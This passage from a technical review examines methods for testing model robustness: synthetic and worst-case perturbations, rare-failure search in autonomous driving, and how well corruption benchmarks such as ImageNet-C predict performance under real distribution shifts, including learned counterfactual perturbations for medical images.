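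In the image experiment, a small network learned to sort grayscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST into ten classes with 91% accuracy. The perturbation added the same amount to every pixel, then clipped values outside the valid range. Brightening changed almost 20% of the predictions, whereas darkening had little effect. As the pictures got brighter, the network labeled fewer of them as sandals or sneakers and more as ankle boots. These changes are more worrying because brightening a picture of a sandal doesn't change its correct label unless clipping has erased the sandal.

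Staying close to the original data may not keep the altered data realistic when the shift is large, although Monteiro and Loubes argue that it does. If the average age is 40 and the 95th percentile is 65, the largest shift adds 25 years to everyone, so a 35-year-old becomes a 60-year-old with the same job, working hours and marital status. Reweighting would instead raise the average age by giving more weight to the older people already in the data, whose records are real. However, when Monteiro and Loubes compared the two methods, moving the cases produced a peak in predicted high incomes around middle age, which they consider more realistic than the result of reweighting.

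### Can a worst case be plausible?

Critics of worst-case testing object that the search may find shifts that would never happen. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, give the example of a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test, because doctors test sick patients more often. If the search can change testing rates without limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests all its healthy patients and none of its sick ones.

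Limiting the size of the shift does not always prevent this. In their simulation, doctors test 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. A search for the worst 20% of each group can therefore select only tested patients from the healthy group and only untested patients from the sick group. This produces the same unrealistic hospital, in which doctors test all of the healthy patients and none of the sick ones.

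Thams and colleagues respond by having the tester name the mechanism that may change. They write the log-odds of a test, the logarithm of the probability of testing divided by the probability of not testing, as

$$\log\frac{P_\delta(\text{test}\mid y)}{1-P_\delta(\text{test}\mid y)}=\eta(y)+\delta_0+\delta_1 y,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and $\eta(y)$ is the original log-odds. The number $\delta_0$ changes testing for everyone and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for the sick. If the tester fixes $\delta_1=0$ and allows $\delta_0$ to vary between −2 and 2, the testing rates range from 5% of healthy and 27% of sick patients to 73% and 95%. Sick patients always get more tests than healthy ones. Within this range, reducing testing hurt the model more than increasing it, and a slight increase even helped. That tells a hospital which change of policy to watch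 for.

With many mechanisms, the search becomes difficult. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the expected loss for small shifts by

$$L(\delta)\approx L(0)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta,$$

where $\delta$ lists all the changes, and the vector $g$ and matrix $H$ come from the original data. For a single yes-or-no attribute, $g$ measures how closely errors go together with that attribute among otherwise comparable cases. If the model errs more often on patients with a test, more testing raises the loss.

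They tried this on a classifier that predicts gender from artificial faces. The search could alter 31 log-odds, such as those of an older woman being bald or a young woman wearing lipstick, with a limit of 2 on the length of $\delta$. Because the faces were artificial, they could generate new ones for each shift and measure the true accuracy. It fell from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, a drop of 3.8 percentage points. A search that estimated losses by reweighting the original data found shifts that lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. One typical shift from their method also lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

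Searching for the worst case can also understate accuracy. The reweighting search estimated 82.1% accuracy under the shifts it chose, but the true figure was 88.9%. Some estimates are too low by chance, and a search for the lowest accuracy tends to select those. A tester should therefore measure the loss again on fresh data after choosing a shift.

Constraints can answer the objection about plausibility, but someone has to know which constraints to set. Thams and colleagues require data on every attribute whose mechanism may change, and in the face example they could not represent a change in how faces with the same attributes look. They warn that a worst case can give false confidence if it leaves out an important shift. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends first choosing plausible types of shift, then setting their size from past periods of stress. This is sensible, but it can underestimate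 a crisis larger than any on record.

Small, harmful changes also happen without an attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that a noise-trained classifier was 57% accurate on ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise themselves, but only 10% accurate on the published noisy images. The published images had been JPEG-compressed, a change people can hardly see. Still, robustness to worst-case perturbations correlates only weakly with robustness to natural shifts, so a worst-case score is a poor substitute for testing the shift the tester expects.

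### Searching for rare failures

Random testing works well if failures are common. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) simulated a truck whose sensors misjudge the position of a nearby vehicle. A simple driver model from the research literature crashed in 40% of random runs, but a commercial planner, the software that decides how the truck moves, had no crashes in 2,000 runs. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the planner's crash rate under the simulated noise is below about 0.15%.

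Importance sampling can estimate much lower rates. The tester draws disturbances $\epsilon_i$ from a distribution $q$ that causes more failures than the assumed distribution $p$, then corrects for the difference:

$$\hat P(\text{failure})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\epsilon_i\text{ causes a failure}]\,\frac{p(\epsilon_i)}{q(\epsilon_i)}.$$

Suppose a system fails when a Gaussian error exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about three times in 100,000. If $q$ is the same bell curve centered on four standard deviations, half of the draws cause a failure. With 1,000 draws, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of about 7% of the true rate. Ordinary random sampling would need about seven million draws for the same precision. Gains in practice can be much smaller. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018)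 estimated accident rates in a highway scenario 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary sampling.

The estimate can be badly wrong if $q$ misses some failures. If the system also fails when the error is below minus four standard deviations, the new bell curve will almost never produce such a case. The estimate will then be half the true rate, with no sign of the mistake in the results. If $q$ occasionally produces a neglected type of failure, that draw gets an enormous weight and makes the estimate unstable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem for language models.

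Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the failure rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that some failure is almost always possible in driving, because an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment. They therefore search for the sequence of disturbances with the highest probability that still ends in failure:

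$$\max_{\epsilon_0,\dots,\epsilon_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(\epsilon_t\mid u_t)\quad\text{subject to a failure at time }T,$$

where $u_t$ is the situation at time $t$. A reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards by trial and error, chooses the disturbances. At each step its reward is $\log p(\epsilon_t\mid u_t)$, so unlikely disturbances cost more. A run that ends without a failure brings a penalty that depends on how narrowly the system avoided one.

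Lee and colleagues used the method to look for near collisions in simulations of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. They also developed a version that finds cases where a new system fails and an older one does not, which is useful for checking an update.

These rewards need careful balancing. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that a program rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never find a failure. In their simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian, Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems with few helpful rewards, found failures that other methods missed, without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

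Warner and colleagues tested the commercial truck planner with adaptive stress testing and with a method that trains a generative model on the most dangerous disturbances found so far. Adaptive stress testing caused crashes in 94.6% of 300 runs, and the generative model in 3.1%. These percentages measure how often each search produced a crash, not the planner's crash rate. The generative model's crashes were much more probable under the assumed noise. They were also more varied, whereas adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. The researchers attributed five of the generative model's nine crashes to the planner. In the other four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

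The most likely failure depends on the assumed noise model. Under independent Gaussian noise with a single $\sigma$, the probability density falls as the noise vector gets longer, so the most likely failure is the one nearest to the undisturbed input, as in the half-space example. This can change when errors are correlated. Suppose a truck crashes if one position reading is wrong by 6 meters, or if ten readings in a row are each wrong by 2 meters in the same direction. With independent errors and a standard deviation of 1 meter, the sum of squares is 36 for the single large error and 40 for the ten smaller ones, so the large error is about seven times as likely. If the standard deviation stays the same but every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the corresponding sums, adjusted for the correlation, are 324 and 4.4, so the run of smaller errors is overwhelmingly more likely.

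Warner and colleagues assumed Gaussian errors whose standard deviation grows with distance, rather than measuring the noise of a real sensor. They treated this as the most noise that a safety specification would allow, and reason that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But their model draws new noise at every time step, whereas a real sensor may make the same error for several seconds. Such a sensor could stay within the permitted standard deviation and still cause crashes to which the search would assign an extremely low probability.

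## Do results under synthetic perturbations predict results on real shifts?

Models that do well under synthetic perturbations usually do well on real shifted data too, but both scores tend to rise with a model's accuracy on ordinary data, which the tester already knows. A synthetic test is therefore useful as a forecast only if it predicts something that ordinary accuracy doesn't. Published findings range from almost no extra predictive value to strong agreement between synthetic and real results, partly because researchers have compared different quantities.

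### Effective robustness and the problem of ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ordinary data, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on shifted data, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from the ordinary accuracy. They estimate $\beta$ from 78 standard models, which had only the usual ImageNet training and no special method for robustness. They convert each accuracy to log-odds, fit a straight line, and convert back:

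$$\log\frac{\beta(a)}{1-\beta(a)}=c+m\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 68%. Suppose the line predicts 68% accuracy on shifted data for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 79% for a model with 90%. In the earlier example, the model that falls from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of 7 points, and the model that falls from 90% to 76% has −3 points. The method requires a clear trend among standard models, which usually exists for image classifiers but not for some tabular datasets.

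A model with high effective robustness can still be a poor choice. One ResNet-50 trained on defocused images has an effective robustness of 1.3 points on ImageNetV2, but it classifies only 32% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the standard version. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a robustness method is added to a given model.

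The invented example below shows why ordinary accuracy matters. The expected accuracies come from straight lines fitted to the four models, and all figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Real shift | Synthetic shift | Expected, real | Expected, synthetic | Residual, real | Residual, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 51 | 29 | 50 | 30 | +1 | −1 |
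| B | 70 | 59 | 43 | 60 | 40 | −1 | +3 |
| C | 80 | 69 | 47 | 70 | 50 | −1 | −3 |
| D | 90 | 81 | 61 | 80 | 60 | +1 | +1 |

The real and synthetic accuracies have a correlation of 0.98, but their residuals (actual minus expected accuracy) have a correlation of 0. A buyer could use the synthetic test to pick model D, but ordinary accuracy would lead to the same choice. A researcher who improved B's training until it did unusually well on the synthetic test would have no reason to expect a gain on the real shift.

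Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between classifiers' robustness on video frames and their accuracy under changes of brightness, hue and saturation. Taori and colleagues later argued that ordinary accuracy partly explains this result. After accounting for it and using more carefully cleaned video data, they found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. They also tested a model trained on images with altered saturation. When the saturation changed, this model lost only 1 point of accuracy, while a baseline model lost 12. On video, it lost 18 points and the baseline lost 19.

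### Weak prediction on ImageNetV2, with exceptions

The testbed of Taori and colleagues covers 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Among the standard models, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. People do about equally well on both test sets, so the models' lower scores on ImageNetV2 don't simply mean that its photographs are harder to recognize.

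For the remaining models, Taori and colleagues asked whether synthetic tests predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Average accuracy under corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with it, and accuracy under adversarial attacks (small worst-case perturbations) had a correlation of −0.05. Three networks with nearly the same ordinary accuracy show how far the measures can diverge:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
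|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | 2.1 |

Adding the two augmentation methods raised accuracy under corruptions by almost 17 points but effective robustness by less than 1. The network trained on more classes did worse under corruptions and better on ImageNetV2. Across the testbed, training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always help.

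The correlation of 0.24 could be this low even if robustness to corruptions had a small real benefit. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 mostly lies between −1 and 2 points, so there is little variation to predict, and part of it comes from chance differences between test images. But a benefit that small would not matter to most users.

Accuracy under corruptions was the better predictor of effective robustness on still frames from two video collections, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52. Accuracy under attacks was the better predictor on a test of consistency between frames, in which a model fails if it misclassifies any of up to 20 similar frames around a chosen one. The correlations there were 0.84 on the first collection and 0.70 on the second. This makes sense, because nearby frames differ only slightly and the test counts the worst of them. However, on the first collection, adversarially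 trained ResNet-50 models averaged 8.5 percentage points lower accuracy on these worst frames than the plain version.

Individual corruptions also varied a great deal. The table gives correlations between effective robustness under a synthetic test and under three natural ones.

| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | Consistency between video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
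| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | −0.64 |

No single corruption predicts all three. The negative figure for fog probably comes from the adversarially trained models, which are consistent between frames but do badly on corruptions that change an image's low frequencies.

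A test suite built from brightness and saturation might predict real shifts less well than the figures above suggest. Taori and colleagues tried over 40 synthetic measures, and some would look good by chance. Those figures also come from the published ImageNet-C image files. When Taori and colleagues applied the brightness change themselves, its correlation with ImageNetV2 fell from 0.56 to 0.34. A perturbation that predicts robustness well is also not necessarily useful for training. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2.

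### The case for corruption suites

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) replied to an early version of this work, which had covered only ImageNetV2 and one video collection. They ran tests on four new datasets and found that results under synthetic perturbations predicted results on some real shifts but not others.

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of them. Training with AugMix and DeepAugment reduced the error to 53.2%. DeepAugment alters images by passing them through a neural network with distorted internal signals. The error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so better ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gain. Pretraining on about ten times as much labeled data reduced the ImageNet-R error only to 62.8%.

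The most direct test of a corruption suite used 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved results on these photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is a controlled proxy for real-world robustness. The test supports this conclusion for the direction of the improvements on blur, but it doesn't show that they were of similar size, and it provides little evidence about weather or sensor noise.

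The other two datasets gave less support. On photographs of shop fronts, a ResNet-50 trained on North American shops had an error rate of 27% on new shops from the same region and 57% on French shops. Training with DeepAugment raised the error rate on French shops to 59%, and AugMix lowered it to 55%. Changes of year and camera had little effect on any model. The other dataset contains photographs of clothing that vary in size, viewpoint and how much of the item is hidden. The gains there were about what the models' higher scores on ordinary data would predict.

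Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that image augmentation makes models rely less on texture. This helps with blur and with paintings, whose textures differ from those of photographs, but not with unfamiliar building styles.

Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R to their testbed, where the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points. This confirms the main result. Over all the models they compared, the correlation between corruption results and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35. It was 0.76 among models that used a robustness method other than adversarial training or extra data.

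The gap between those two correlations shows that a suite can track progress within one family of methods but fail to do so across families. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images did far better on ImageNet-R than expected from their corruption scores. They may have seen many renditions in training, because Instagram users post such pictures, whereas ImageNet's creators excluded them. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups of researchers' measurements agree on these networks, though the groups disagree about what ImageNet-C can serve as a proxy for.

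### Building a suite to track natural shifts

If some corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts better than others, choosing corruptions more carefully might improve the predictions. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) start with 40 candidate corruptions and measure the overlap between every pair with the score described earlier, which gives each corruption a list of 40 scores. They use a clustering algorithm to group corruptions with similar lists, and increase the number of groups until the average correlation between lists in the same group exceeds 0.5. This results in six groups: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artifacts, color distortions, and a mixed group that is harder to interpret.

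Across 21 models, the accuracy drops for two corruptions in the same group had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for two corruptions in different groups.

Next, they generated 1,000 random suites for each of several designs and correlated the models' average drop on each suite with their drop on five natural test sets. Three features of a suite raised the correlation:

- Covering more groups helped. With six corruptions in total, the average correlation was 0.67 for two groups, 0.69 for three and 0.72 for six.
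- Suites with equal numbers from every group did better. In suites of 12 corruptions, it was 0.74 when the groups were balanced and 0.68 when they were most unbalanced.
- Larger suites did better too. With all six groups, going from one corruption per group to three raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.75.

The next table compares the best design, which has three corruptions from each group, with two existing benchmarks. ImageNet-P measures how often a model's prediction changes as an image changes slightly. The last column gives the correlations that Taori and colleagues found for their average over corruptions, after adjusting for ordinary accuracy.

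| Natural test set | Balanced suites, accuracy drop | ImageNet-C, accuracy drop | ImageNet-P | Corruption average, effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.56 | about 0 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.51 | not given |
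| Mean of all five | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | |

On average, the balanced suites predicted natural drops better than ImageNet-C did, but the difference is modest for a comparison of 21 related models. The balanced suites better predicted drops on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the drawings, while ImageNet-C was better for ImageNetV2 and slightly better for ObjectNet. Laugros and colleagues could not explain the ImageNetV2 result.

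Ordinary accuracy may explain this. An accuracy drop removes the influence of ordinary accuracy only if each extra point of it brings exactly one extra point on the shifted data, as in the invented example. If it brings 1.1 points on the real shift and 1.2 on the synthetic one, both drops shrink as models become more accurate, so the drops correlate even if the two kinds of robustness are otherwise unrelated. On ImageNetV2, where ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly, the correlation is 0.86 when robustness is measured by accuracy drops and 0.24 when it is measured by effective robustness. The two correlations are closest on ImageNet-R, where ordinary accuracy is less predictive.

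Laugros and colleagues recognize that comparing drops requires models with similar ordinary accuracy, and they consider theirs similar enough. But their set includes a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, which Taori and colleagues measured at 70% and 76%, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, similar to a network that scored 62% in Taori and colleagues' testbed. The two studies used different models and slightly different corruptions, so ordinary accuracy may not account for the whole gap. Someone would have to repeat the balanced-suite experiment using effective robustness to know how much of the advantage remains.

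### Real weather on the road

The shifts so far mostly change what is in the picture or how someone made it. Fog and snow are closer to what a corruption suite tries to imitate. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares synthetic corruptions with real ones for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The usual score is the mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the prediction and the label by the number in at least one of them, then averages over the classes.

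All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The researchers applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 to images from the Cityscapes validation set, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. For the real shift, they used ACDC, a dataset of photographs of similar streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They correlated the models' scores on the corrupted images with their scores on ACDC.

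| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that researchers need not collect shifted images. The first conclusion is reasonable for snow, but the second goes too far given their own results for fog and night. A car maker that chose a model by its score in synthetic fog would learn little about how the model performs in real fog. Scores under synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, would predict that performance better.

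Visual resemblance was therefore a poor guide to how well a synthetic corruption predicted the models' scores. The synthetic snow looks different from real snow, but it predicted the scores best. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. For fog, the cause may be that the standard corruption ignores distance, although the paper did not test this.

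These are correlations between raw scores, so ordinary performance could again explain some of the agreement. If $r_{SR}$ is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and $r_{SC}$ and $r_{RC}$ are their correlations with the score on clean images, the correlation that remains after allowing for the clean score is

$$r_{SR\cdot C}=\frac{r_{SR}-r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}.$$

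With $r_{SR}=0.759$, the correlation that remains after controlling for the clean score is 0.62 if the clean score has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two scores. It falls to 0.33 if those correlations are both 0.8, and to almost zero if they are both 0.87. All three cases are plausible. The low figure for fog shows that clean performance doesn't raise every correlation, so the type of corruption must matter too.

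### Do these studies conflict?

The headline results look contradictory, but the studies answer different questions:

| Study | Task | Real shift | What the researchers compared | Allowance for ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Classification | New photographs, video frames | Effective robustness | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly classification | Renditions, blur, shop fronts, clothing | Whether a method helps on both | Partly |
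| Laugros and colleagues | Classification | Five natural test sets | Accuracy drops | Partly |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Segmentation | Weather and night | Raw scores | No |

The correlations of 0.24 on new photographs and 0.87 on snow can both be correct. ImageNetV2's photographs have no added noise or fog, so there is little reason to expect a corruption suite to predict effective robustness on them. But real and synthetic snow damage images in at least some of the same ways.

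The studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. To isolate the effect of the measure, a researcher could take the models and images of Agnihotri and colleagues and compute effective robustness from the clean Cityscapes scores. If the correlation stayed high, performance under synthetic weather would predict performance under real weather beyond what clean scores predict. If it fell to around 0.2, the apparent disagreement between the studies would come mostly from the choice of measure.

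Whether to adjust the correlation for clean accuracy depends on the decision being made. An operator choosing one of ten models cares about accuracy in snow, whatever produces it, and can use the raw correlation as long as the synthetic test ranks the models better than clean accuracy does. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method will help in snow needs the correlation that remains after the adjustment. Neither correlation measures how much accuracy a model will lose in deployment. Simulating one specific cause of the shift may help estimate that loss, as in the simulated scanner changes for medical images.

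### Large pretrained models

All the models in the classification studies date from 2021 or earlier. Recent tests that pair synthetic and real shifts for large pretrained models are rare. In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with publicly available weights on both kinds of shift, using questions about videos. The synthetic part applies 12 corruptions to driving and everyday videos. The real part has 572 driving videos recorded in rain, snow, fog or darkness, with three multiple-choice questions each.

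Some rankings reversed on real footage. The 8-billion-parameter MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the same-size Cosmos-Reason2 under all four synthetic driving conditions, by 0.5 points in fog to 3.7 in snow, but lost to it in all four on real footage.

Such reversals are a reason to be cautious about choosing between similar models by their synthetic scores. However, 23 models form 253 pairs, so a few striking reversals would be likely even if the overall rankings agreed well. Each real condition also has only about 430 questions on average, which gives each model's accuracy a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points. The two parts also use different scenes and questions. The synthetic driving videos come from a collection about accidents, and software generated and checked their questions. People wrote or revised the questions for the real footage. A model may therefore do better on the real part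 because it handles those questions well, not because it copes with rain.

The synthetic videos have clean counterparts with identical questions, so within the synthetic part we can check how much the corrupted videos reveal about the models beyond their ordinary accuracy. Across the 23 models, the published scores on clean and corrupted videos have a correlation of 0.99. The corruptions lower every model's score by between 8 and 11 points but hardly change the order. For example, MiniCPM-V leads Cosmos-Reason2 by 2.2 points on the clean videos and by 2.3 on the corrupted ones.

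More accurate models also lose slightly less accuracy when the videos are corrupted. Each extra point of accuracy on the clean videos goes with about 1.1 extra points on the corrupted ones, the same pattern that makes accuracy drops misleading in the comparison of image suites. The real videos have no clean versions, so nobody can calculate the accuracy drop on real videos or effective robustness from these data.

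Training on the synthetic videos improved accuracy on real ones. He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on corrupted videos and their questions, and its accuracy on the real footage rose from 76.7% to 81.1%. In a separate setting where the model reasons before answering, training with guidance based on the clean version of each video raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.4%. These gains are larger than the changes from most augmentations on ImageNetV2. Part of the improvement may come from practice with driving scenes and this style of question. Training on the clean versions of the same videos would show how much the corruptions contributed.

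Despite this mixed record, some recent papers treat corruption suites as established stand-ins for real shifts. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the ImageNet-C framework as "extensively validated to reflect realistic distribution shifts". The evidence supports a narrower description, since agreement with real data has ranged from strong for snow to weak for fog. The paper's method sorts unlabeled test inputs so that likely mistakes come first, and it ranked first or second in all 18 settings tested, six of which used corrupted data. These results show that the method works on corrupted inputs, but its advantage under a real change of weather or camera is still untested.

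Papers sometimes describe synthetic shifts as natural. *Mint* (2025) presents a method for adapting vision-language models to corrupted images, but its limitations section calls the shifts it studied "natural distribution shifts". Simulated corruptions are synthetic under the definition of Taori and colleagues. A reader who took the label literally could mistake a result on artificial noise and blur for evidence about unaltered photographs.

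## Can a perturbation model be learned from data?

Given enough examples, a generative model can learn to imitate a change that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as the difference between two makes of scanner. In chest X-rays, learned perturbations have predicted the effects of some real shifts much better than changes in brightness or blur. But they are harder to check, because a generator may alter parts of the image that should stay the same.

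### Learning from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start with pairs of images, each consisting of an original $x$ and a perturbed version $\tilde x$, such as the same room under two different lights. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three networks. The encoder receives both images and summarizes how they differ in a list of numbers $z$, the latent code. The decoder $g$ rebuilds $\tilde x$ from $x$ and $z$. The prior network receives only $x$ and predicts which codes are likely. Training maximizes

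$$\mathbb E_{q(z\mid \tilde x,x)}\bigl[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid \tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution over codes and $p(z\mid x)$ is the prior's. The expectation rewards accurate rebuilding, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes codes that are unlikely under the prior.

After training, the tester needs only the prior and the decoder. If the prior has mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the permitted perturbations of $x$ are

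$$\mathcal S(x)=\bigl\{\,g(\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u,\;x)\;:\;\|u\|_2\le\epsilon\,\bigr\}.$$

This is a ball in the space of codes, which the decoder turns into a set of images. The tester can draw $u$ from the ball at random or search the ball for the worst case. The data can also guide the choice of the radius $\epsilon$. In an experiment with corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a radius of 10.2 was enough to include the codes of three quarters of the perturbed images.

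Wong and Kolter want the learned set of perturbed images to contain a close match for each real one, and random draws from the set to produce such matches with reasonably high probability. They prove that good enough training achieves both. However, the set may still contain unrealistic images, since even a set of all possible images would contain every real one.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the generator learned 12 corruptions at their highest severity. The table gives the percent accuracy of four classifiers. The new corruptions are three that training did not include.

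| Classifier's training images | Clean | The 12 corruptions | New corruptions | Worst case, $\epsilon=10.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Worst cases from the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

The classifier trained on corrupted images handles the corruptions but fails on most worst cases. Some of these failures may be on images that no real corruption would produce. The classifiers in the last two rows also have an advantage in the last column because they were trained on the same learned set.

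The other main experiment used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting, to train models that label the material at each pixel. Under varied lighting, training on the real photographs gave 45.2% accuracy, and training on worst cases from the learned set gave 41.7%. In the worst case at the largest radius, training on the real photographs gave 27.1%, and training on the learned set's worst cases gave 35.4%. Training with generated lighting therefore improved worst-case robustness but was less effective on average than training with real lighting.

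### Changing the scanner in an X-ray

Pairs are difficult to collect in medicine, since hospitals have little reason to X-ray a patient twice on different machines. Stammel and colleagues instead learned from unpaired images with a record of the scanner and the patient's sex. They assumed a simple causal graph in which scanner and recorded sex both affect the image but not each other. Everything else about the image, including the patient's anatomy, goes into latent variables $u$:

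$$x=f(u,\text{scanner},\text{sex}).$$

The generator makes a counterfactual perturbation by inferring $u$ from the original image, changing the scanner or recorded-sex value, and decoding again with the same $u$. If this works, changing the scanner value produces the image that the other scanner would have recorded of the same patient.

The researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner (Philips or IDC) or from patients of one recorded sex. They compared each classifier's change in performance on counterfactual images with its change on real images from the other group. They matched the real groups by age and pneumonia status so that differences in these would not distort the comparison. For mammograms, the classifiers sorted images into four categories of breast density, and the researchers matched the groups by density. The simple perturbations were Gaussian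 blur and changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and gamma (which mainly affects mid-tones).

| Shift | Pearson, counterfactual | Pearson, best simple perturbation | Kendall, counterfactual | Kendall, best simple perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
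| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower |

These correlations are less useful for choosing between models than they look. The X-ray scanner experiment pools 18 classifiers, nine for each direction of the change. Performance fell on Philips images and rose on IDC images, and the counterfactual test predicted the direction correctly for every classifier. A test that predicted only the direction and ordered the nine classifiers within each group at random would correctly order all 81 pairs that combine the two groups and about half of the other 72. Its expected Kendall correlation would be 81/153 = 0.53. The reported value is 0.49, so there is little sign that the test could rank the performance changes of classifiers facing the same change of scanner. For recorded sex, the correlation of 0.70 is too high to explain this way.

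Stammel and colleagues report the correlations without significance tests because the pooled observations are not independent, since they share network designs, training procedures and test images.

The next table shows the mean absolute error for each target group, in hundredths of the performance score. The score is average precision for X-rays and the area under the ROC curve for mammograms. Both measure how well a classifier ranks cases. The last column uses the simple perturbation that did best on each target, though a tester would not know in advance which one that was.

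| Target group | Counterfactual error | Lowest error of a simple perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Philips X-rays | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| IDC X-rays | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Male patients | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Female patients | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Senograph 2000D mammograms | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Lorad Selenia mammograms | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Clearview CSm mammograms | 0.3 | 1.3 |

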